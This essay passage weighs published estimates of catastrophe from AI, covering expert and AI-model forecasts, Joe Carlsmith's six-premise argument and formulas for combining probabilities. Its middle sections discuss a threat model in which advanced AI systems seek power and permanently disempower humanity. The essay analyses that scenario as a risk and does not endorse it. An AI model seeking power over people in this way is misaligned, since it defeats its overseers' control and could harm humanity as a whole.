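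Ignorance may therefore explain why some researchers have never worried about AI, but it explains much less of the disagreement among people who know the arguments. A listener shouldn't dismiss the researchers' 5% estimate just because many of them couldn't define instrumental convergence.

### The expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The panel was asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers ("slow progress") and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress"). The conditional figures below come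 from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| With rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a catastrophe could get. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened.

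The overall figures are closer to those for the slow scenario than to those for the rapid one. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecast of 2% by 2050 would mean the panel gave rapid progress a 25% chance (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%). This is only a rough guide, because medians don't always combine this way and progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI, so a listener might give rapid progress a 50% chance. That raises the forecast from 2% to 3% for 2050, and from 5% to 6% for 2100. As with the 2022 tournament, correcting for the speed of AI closes only a little of the gap with the most worried thinkers.

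The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the panel's overall figures with Amodei's 25% estimate, which it misreports as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction by 2036 is easier to compare. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than five times as high, for a far worse event and an earlier deadline. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert's estimate rises to 5%, which is still less than half of Hubinger's. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain this gap.

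These forecasts depend heavily on the scale of the catastrophe. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 have a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing special is done to reduce them. That is far higher than the panel's 0.3%, but they counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the panel's figure was for the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people.

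Experts in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe on the panel's scale by 2100 at 12%. The panel put it at 5%, after four years in which AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. The experts may have become less worried, but it seems more likely that the institute asked different experts.

### Four AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

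The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that every week each model searches the web, chooses which sources to read and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows the individual forecasts and their median. On 10 September, the median probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times the expert panel's, and slightly higher than the experts' figures for rapid progress.

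For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two forecasts add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 was far below all of them, including the other model from the same company.

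With so few models, the median depends heavily on which ones are included. If a new model with an estimate of 8% replaced Opus 5, the median for 2050 would rise to about 7%, even with no new evidence about the danger. A week-to-week change in the dashboard could therefore come from a change of models, which is worth checking before concluding that the danger has changed.

### How far to trust the models

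The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that most of the leading AI forecasters are specialised systems, and that general-purpose models like those on the dashboard are about six months behind.

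Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is a less traditional question, though, and there are already signs that the models forecast less well on unfamiliar ones. The institute found about a year ago that AI models did much worse when it asked how likely one event was if another happened first. Experts told Alexander that the models were probably still worse at this than top superforecasters. This matters for AIRO, which includes such forecasts. For example, its forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had expected.

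AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. It did so in September.

Agreement between AI models is weak evidence too, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first AI Impacts question, without letting them search the web. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

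The similarity of these 241 answers is less impressive than it would be if 241 people had reached them separately. 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models plausibly give an average of what humans have written, shaped by their later training. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, all 241 together would be about as informative as two independent forecasters.

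One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk leaves open whether this is because their assessments of the danger are more accurate or because their training text or later training differed.

All this makes it risky to use AI forecasts as an independent check on a famous thinker. Hinton's 10–20% has appeared in many articles, some of which were probably in the models' training text, and AIRO's models can find more when they search. Someone who adjusts their estimate toward Hinton's and then toward AIRO's may be counting part of Hinton's opinion twice. AIRO seems more useful as a summary of the public debate, and it deserves about as much weight as one careful forecaster who has read very widely but hasn't discussed the question with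 anyone.

### Two camps with the same median

A median gives the middle answer but doesn't show how far the other answers are from it. If 100 experts all put the risk at 5%, the median and the mean are both 5%. If 49 of them say 0.1%, two say 5% and 49 say 50%, the median is still 5%, but the mean is about 25%.

A thinker who says 50% is alone in the first group, but almost half the experts in the second group agree, and the outliers there are the two people at the median. If those two raised their estimates to 50%, the median would rise from 5% to 50%, although only 2% of the group had changed their minds.

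The researchers AI Impacts surveyed are between these extremes. Their probabilities look more like a gradual spread than the two camps that Field's clusters of belief suggest. Half the people who answered the first question gave 5% or less, and at least a quarter gave 19% or more. The top 5% of answers, from about 66 people, were 70% or higher, and at least as many people said 0%. The high answers raise the mean to more than three times the median.

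Hinton's private estimate of more than 50% is ten times the researchers' median, yet dozens of them gave figures that high. Many others gave very low figures, as LeCun does. A reporter who writes that a thinker's estimate is ten times the expert median should also say how many of the experts gave a number at least as high.

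## Joe Carlsmith's six premises: weighing an argument instead of its author

Comparing Hinton's estimate with thousands of others shows how unusual it is, but finding out which part of the question they disagree about requires the reasoning behind the numbers. In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published the reasoning behind his own estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the question into six premises and gives each a probability, so anyone who disagrees with the total can change the probability of the premise they doubt and recalculate.

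### Six probabilities that multiply to 5%

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His premises all have a deadline of 2070:

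1. Timing, 65%: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%: people have strong incentives to build them.
3. Difficulty, 40%: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Damage, 65%: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
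5. Disempowerment, 40%: the problem grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power in any situation, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met. He also expected tests to expose many faulty systems before deployment. As for disempowerment, a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might respond effectively after a disaster of that size.

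Carlsmith put little trust in the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By March 2022 he had raised his estimate to above 10%. In a talk that month, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said he had become more worried about the four premises from incentives to disempowerment but hadn't settled on new figures. Raising each of those four by only about a fifth, to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, doubles the total to just over 10%.

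His newest figure is from November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried since 2022.

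### Twelve reviewers and their totals

Open Philanthropy also asked others to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and an anonymous software engineer. Their overall estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

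Publishing the reasoning showed what people disagreed about, though it didn't produce agreement. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at about 2% for very different reasons. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. The engineer put that at 90% but thought the trillion dollars of damage had only a 10% chance of happening.

A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has settled the questions of timing and incentives can set both premises to 100%. This raises the engineer's total to about 5%, Carlsmith's to about 10% and Wallace's to about 21%. (Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, so his totals are for disempowerment.) Someone who had heard only "2%" from each reviewer couldn't have known that Wallace's estimate should rise so much more. The calculation is rough, because a reviewer surprised by how early AI arrived might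 also change their mind about how well people would control it.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar point with invented figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, one person could reach a p(doom) of about 20% by giving every step even odds, and another by being sure that transformative AI is coming but thinking it probably won't take over. If transformative AI then arrived, the first person's estimate would double and the second's wouldn't change.

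### Where the disagreement is

In 2022 and 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Open Philanthropy paid for most of this project too. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 with Carlsmith's and those of the nine invited reviewers who gave a figure for every premise.

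| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 10–90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |

The reviewers disagreed most about difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad gave them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept the other figures, the total would have been 0.7% instead of 0.00002%. The pattern holds without Thorstad. Among the other eight reviewers, difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the spread in the totals (measured by ratios), timing for a fifth, and incentives for almost none.

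Part of the disagreement is over attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish what Carlsmith's argument needs. That is a good reason not to treat the difficulty premise as proved, but it isn't positive evidence that power-seeking will be easy to avoid, which a figure of 0.1% needs.

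The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their figures imply a 42% chance that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to make than unsafe ones, compared with his 21%. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that this would lead to existential catastrophe, compared with his 25%. They mostly disagreed with him about how well the world would respond, which isn't a question about machine learning.

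Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He accepted that he had to lower it at least a little, because he would have become more worried if they had given higher figures.

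Rohin Shah filled in the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures, according to the Alignment Newsletter, and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. His agreement with Carlsmith is stronger evidence because he hadn't seen those figures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the invited reviewers, gave exactly Carlsmith's figures for incentives, difficulty and damage, perhaps because he had seen them first. But Shah used Carlsmith's premises, so if splitting the question this way distorts the answer, it probably distorted both their estimates.

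### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Soares thinks it does distort the answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praises the report as clear and well reasoned but considers 5% much too low. He and Yudkowsky worry about what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, making almost any event look unlikely by listing enough steps it supposedly requires.

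One cause is reluctance to be very confident. A person who never gives any step more than 90% can give at most 53% to an outcome that requires six steps, and at most 12% to one that requires twenty, however likely the outcome really is.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everyone's incentives to prevent it, that would be strong evidence that people were bad at controlling them. The probability of disempowerment should then be much higher than it seems today, so someone who answers from today's point of view will give too low an estimate.

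A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. One of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 6% risk from losing control of AGI, if people develop it by 2070, and another 6% from other AGI-related catastrophes. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises.

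Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can hide how much has to go wrong. A single vivid story about AI taking over can feel likely because the listener doesn't consider each thing it requires. Something similar happened in the AI Impacts survey, where the median estimate for one route to extinction was higher than the median for all routes together.

The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Soares would rather list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who names six such things and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, will put survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. In this case, the same reluctance to give probabilities near 100% makes the risk look higher rather than lower.

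Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to the longer version. A better check is to ask people for a direct estimate as well as an estimate for each step. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Part of that gap may come from the multiple-stage fallacy, and part from combining many people's answers one premise at a time.

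### Averaging premises or averaging conclusions

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true. Maria gives each premise a probability of 0.9 and Tom gives each 0.1, both judging the second on the assumption that the first is true. Maria's probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and Tom's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the average is 41%. But if a listener averages their probabilities for each premise first, each premise gets 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

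The results differ because the first premise is also a test of Maria and Tom. If it turns out to be true, Maria will have given it nine times the probability Tom did. A listener who trusted them equally before should then trust Maria nine times as much as Tom, which makes the probability of the second premise 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Multiplying that by the 50% for the first premise gives 41%. Averaging their estimates for each premise before multiplying gives Tom equal weight on the second premise even if he was badly wrong about the first.

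With two premises, the general rule is

average of the conclusions = product of the average premises + covariance

where the covariance measures how far people who give a high figure for one premise also give a high figure for the other. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the gap between 25% and 41%. If Maria had said 0.9 and 0.1, and Tom 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance would be −0.16. Both would conclude 9%, yet averaging the premises first would still give 25%, which neither of them believes.

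Carlsmith's reviewers were more like the original Maria and Tom. For the nine in the table, multiplying each person's six figures together and then averaging the results gives 11%, while averaging the figures for each premise first and then multiplying those averages gives 5.6%.

A single person can make the same mistake. Suppose you think society is equally likely to be careless or careful with new technology, and that each of the two premises has a probability of 0.9 if it is careless and 0.1 if it is careful. Each premise then has a 50% chance of being true, but the chance that both are true is 41%. Multiplying 50% by 50% would give you 25%, because it ignores that the first premise being true is evidence that society is careless, which makes the second more likely.

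Averaging experts' conclusions is a poor method, though, when they know about different premises. Suppose an argument has two premises. An engineer has good reasons to give the first 90% but is guessing when she gives the second 50%. A political scientist guesses 50% for the first and has good reasons to give the second 10%. Their conclusions are 45% and 5%, which average 25%. Taking the probability of each premise from the person who understands it gives 90% × 10% = 9%.

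It would make more sense to ask machine learning researchers about the difficulty premise, and people who study regulation and disasters about damage and disempowerment, than to ask all of them for a p(doom). The second group would need a description of the systems the first group had in mind, because their answers assume that the earlier premises are true. If a machine learning researcher were right about difficulty, that would be little reason to trust her more on damage or disempowerment.

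### When to judge the argument yourself

Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy wanted to lay out its reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff could follow it and either agree or say where it went wrong. Carlsmith says the team knew most people wouldn't read that closely, but hoped some would check parts of the argument. Checking parts is a realistic way to use a long argument. An economist can examine what Carlsmith says about incentives and, if it holds up, trust him a little more on the premises she can't judge.

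It makes sense to stop deferring on a premise once you can assess it about as well as the person you'd defer to. The catastrophe premise is the easiest case, because whether permanent loss of power would ruin humanity's future is largely a moral question, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much with moral questions. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40% on that premise. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

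The difficulty premise is a much harder case. When someone at the 2022 talk asked Carlsmith what qualified him to discuss AI risk when he hadn't worked on AI, he replied that people could assess the basic worry without technical details, though details mattered more for particular methods of making AI safe. He is probably right about the basic worry. But whether this premise deserves 40% or 4% depends on how well those methods will work, and a reader without technical training should still mostly defer on that.

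Readers who judge for themselves also risk being persuaded by a wrong argument. Goldman warned that novices can usually judge technical arguments only indirectly, and they may be responding to an argument's clarity or its fit with what they already believed. Soares's talk at Harvard raised most newcomers' estimates, but that doesn't show he is right. In an argument with six steps, a non-expert might follow five and miss the mistake in the other.

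Carlsmith's reviewers mostly knew the subject well, but after reading the same report they gave total probabilities that differed by a factor of almost four million. A new reader who finds a premise obviously true or false should remember that some reviewers found the opposite. The reader's own estimate is one more to combine with the others, and it deserves a large share of the weight only on the premises they know something about. They can make it more useful by writing down a probability for each premise before looking at anyone else's, as Shah did.

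## Five published estimates combined: what each formula does to the outlier

Anyone combining several people's estimates has to choose a formula, and the common ones give very different results when one person says 95% and another says 0.01%. Five well-known estimates of the risk from AI illustrate this.

| Source | Estimate | Odds | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 95% | 19 to 1 | AI kills everyone, no deadline |
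| Hinton | 15% (middle of 10–20%) | 1 to 5.7 | AI wipes out humanity or takes over, depending on the interview |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey median | 5% | 1 to 19 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline |
| Superforecasters, 2022 median | 0.38% | 1 to 262 | extinction by 2100 |
| LeCun | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | AI wipes out humanity, no deadline |

The five estimates are answers to different questions, so no formula can combine them into a forecast. The results below only show how the formulas behave. Two of the estimates are group medians, and Hinton had already lowered his to allow for other people's views.

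### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean of the five estimates is

(95% + 15% + 5% + 0.38% + 0.01%) / 5 = 23.1%

The median is 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

(19 × 0.176 × 0.0526 × 0.00381 × 0.0001)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0368

Odds of 0.0368 to 1 are a probability of 0.0368/1.0368, or 3.5%.

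| Formula | All five | Without Yudkowsky | Without LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.1% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Median | 5% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.8% | 13.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, Yudkowsky's, which contributes 19 of the 23.1 percentage points. The mean would round to 23.1% whether LeCun's estimate were 0.1% or one in a million.

The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so it gives the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% the same weight as the difference between odds of 1 to 1 and 100 to 1. This makes it very sensitive to estimates near zero. Lowering LeCun's estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001% would reduce the result from 3.5% to 1.4%, and raising it to 1% would increase the result to 8.5%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness here because LeCun doesn't seem to have given the 0.01% figure himself.

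The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to small differences between estimates near 100%. Replacing Yudkowsky's 95% with Yampolskiy's 99.9% gives a geometric mean of odds of 7.5%. Using the 99.999999% that Yampolskiy had given three months earlier raises it to 45%. The ordinary mean is 24.1% in both cases.

The median avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are. Yudkowsky could give any estimate from 5% to 100% without changing it. This protects the median from exaggeration, but it also means the median wouldn't change if Yudkowsky had found a good reason to go from 20% to 95%.

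### When each average makes sense

The mean is right if the listener thinks that one of the five estimates is correct but has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, so each should get a fifth of the weight. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five people are interpreting the same evidence, each with some error, provided they mean their very small and very large numbers literally.

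The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is 97.4% rather than 100%. Someone who separately combined estimates of extinction, permanent dystopia and a good future could have the same problem.

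One solution is to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%, but then the probability of extinction can depend on whether "everything else" counts as one outcome or several. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that, with three or more possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic means both preserve any opinion everyone shares and make the combined probability of an event depend only on people's probabilities for that event.

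The geometric mean of odds has an advantage of its own, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. A panel that uses it reaches the same conclusion whether it combines its members' opinions before or after learning the result of an experiment (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986, *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*).

Suppose an experiment gives a result that all five sources agree is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each source's odds double, so the geometric mean of the odds also doubles, and the combined probability rises from 3.5% to 6.9% whether we update the estimates before or after combining them. The order matters with the arithmetic mean. Combining the estimates first gives 23.1%, which rises to 37.5% when we double the odds, but updating them first gives a mean of 26.8%.

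The listener who thinks one of the five is right should end up at 37.5%. As with Maria and Tom, the result is also evidence about whom to trust. Here it favours Yudkowsky, and a listener who goes back to weighting everyone equally after updating ignores that evidence.

### Trimming and capping

Trimming removes the most extreme estimates at both ends before averaging. Without Yudkowsky and LeCun, the mean is 6.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The choice between the two formulas now changes the result by a factor of about two, down from more than six.

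Trimming removes extreme estimates, and one of them may be the best informed. Trimming is also easy to abuse, since someone who removes only Yudkowsky's estimate can cut the mean from 23.1% to 5.1%. Anyone who trims should decide how many estimates to remove from each end before looking at the numbers.

Capping keeps every estimate but moves extreme ones to a limit. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, considered capping for the AI Impacts survey, where many of the probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 to use in a geometric mean of odds. A single 0% makes that mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

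With the five estimates, the result depends heavily on the limits:

| Limits | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% and 99% | 10.1% |
| 10% and 90% | 22.7% |

The last figure is almost the same as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found a similar match in the survey's forecasts of when AI could automate all work, where using the mean was roughly equivalent to refusing to believe any probability below 10% or above 90%. That is strange in a survey that asked some people when an event would be 10% likely. Adamczewski thinks capping is too subjective for a headline result and used the median instead, with very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

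### Unequal weights

A listener can give more weight in either average to the people they trust more. The table shows both averages as Yudkowsky's weight changes and the other four people split the remaining weight equally.

| Yudkowsky's weight | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 11 | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 5 | 23.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 50.0% | 27.7% |

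Cutting Yudkowsky's weight from a fifth to an eleventh lowers the mean by less than half. Keeping the weight at a fifth and switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result by 85%. Two people could therefore argue at length about how far to trust Yudkowsky without stating which formula they are using, even though that choice affects the result much more.

Another option is to weight each source by the number of people behind it. The survey median comes from 1,321 researchers and the tournament median from 88 superforecasters, so Yudkowsky, Hinton and LeCun would get one vote each out of 1,412. The mean would then be 4.8% and the geometric mean of odds 4.3%. The formulas nearly agree because the survey median gets almost all the weight. But this weighting gives the survey far too much influence, since researchers who share assumptions also share mistakes. Regulators sometimes base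 weights on experts' answers to test questions instead.

People can also assign unequal weights without meaning to. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that when someone averages their view with each new person's, the result depends on the order. The last person always gets half the weight. A listener who adopts LeCun's estimate and then moves halfway toward the superforecasters, the researchers, Hinton and Yudkowsky in turn ends at 52%. In the reverse order, the listener ends at 7.6%.

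A weighted mean must also give each person the same weight for every outcome. Dietrich and List note that it would be natural to trust people more on events in their own field, but if the weights vary between events, the combined probabilities may not add up properly.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

In the US intelligence tournament, the winning team improved its average forecasts by pushing them further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. The usual method raises the combined odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

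extremized odds = (combined odds)^*a*

For example, a forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1. With *a* = 2, these become 5.44 to 1, or 84%.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two reasons for moving a combined forecast away from 50% in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the mean toward the middle. Someone whose best estimate is 1% can guess too high by 20 points but too low by only one. The median avoids this pull, and the geometric mean of odds arguably does too.

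The other reason applies to all three formulas. People who know they are missing information sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. If each is missing something different, the group knows more than any member, so its combined forecast should be more confident than the individual ones.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so a person who sees one flip come up heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two people both say 2/3, their numbers don't show whether they watched the same flip or different flips of that coin. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin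 has come up heads twice, the odds are 4 to 1 and the answer is 4/5.

How far to extremize therefore depends on how much information people share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a close team needs little extremizing and that the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. People who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same experiments. If their average is 5%, extremizing it would count the same reasons for doubt several times.

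The right power is also very uncertain. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremizing formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used methods. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best power for their data was between 1.161 and 3.921. That range is much too wide for the five AI estimates, because the lower power turns their geometric mean of 3.5% into 2.1% and the higher one into 0.0002%.

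It isn't even clear which way to extremize the average. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that an average should move away from the prior, the probability people would have given before seeing their own evidence, rather than toward the nearer end of the scale. If the prior is 10%, the group's evidence has lowered the estimate to 3.5%, and doubling the strength of that evidence lowers it to 1.2%. If the prior is 1%, the evidence has raised the estimate to 3.5%, and doubling its strength raises it to 12%. Nobody knows what the prior for an AI catastrophe should be, so it's safer not to extremize these estimates.

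### Multiplying the odds

If people's evidence is completely independent, a listener can go further and multiply their odds together. Easwaran and colleagues recommend this as a shortcut when the people are also equally reliable. For two people with probabilities *p* and *q*, the result is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and asks an equally good colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging their estimates would make the doctor slightly less confident, which seems wrong because the colleague has confirmed the answer. Multiplying their odds raises the doctor's confidence to 99.9%.

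Multiplying five people's odds together is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds and extremizing it by raising it to the fifth power. For the five AI estimates, this gives a probability of about 1 in 15 million, roughly 1,500 times lower than even LeCun's estimate. The formula treats any estimate below 50% as evidence of safety, so although Hinton offers his 15% as a warning, including it divides the combined odds by almost six.

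Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by changing the break-even point, the probability at which a person's estimate counts as evidence neither way. Suppose three friends in Southern California know that 80% of days there are sunny, and each says that there's an 80% chance of sun on Saturday. None of them has learned anything about Saturday in particular, so the combined probability should stay at 80%. Multiplying their odds would give 98%. To correct this, divide by the odds at the break-even point once for each person after the first:

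combined odds = (product of everyone's odds) / (break-even odds)^(*n* − 1)

For the friends, this is 4³/4², or 4 to 1, which is 80%. For the five AI estimates, it gives these results:

| Break-even point | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000007% |
| 10% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 87% |

Hinton and the researchers have read many of the same papers, but a listener who starts at 1% and multiplies the odds would treat their estimates as two separate pieces of evidence of danger, on top of Yudkowsky's. If one paper doubled everyone's odds, multiplying all five people's odds would count that paper five times and raise the combined odds 32-fold.

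*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use this method to resolve a disagreement between experts. It could work for two doctors who have each run a different test. For Yudkowsky and LeCun, a layperson would have to know how much of their evidence overlaps and what each would have said without the shared evidence, and probably neither man could answer that.

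### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

All these formulas start from a single probability per person, which doesn't show how much evidence that person has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking for more than a probability. He argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance, whereas probability is best suited to randomness.

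Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could answer three questions about the next roll:

- Belief is how strongly the evidence supports a star. You know of one star on six sides, so it is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6.
- Probability is your best estimate of how often a star will come up. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is reasonable.

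Lohn writes an expert's view of AI as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and its plausibility is the first plus the third. The gap between belief and plausibility is therefore ignorance, which is 3/6 here.

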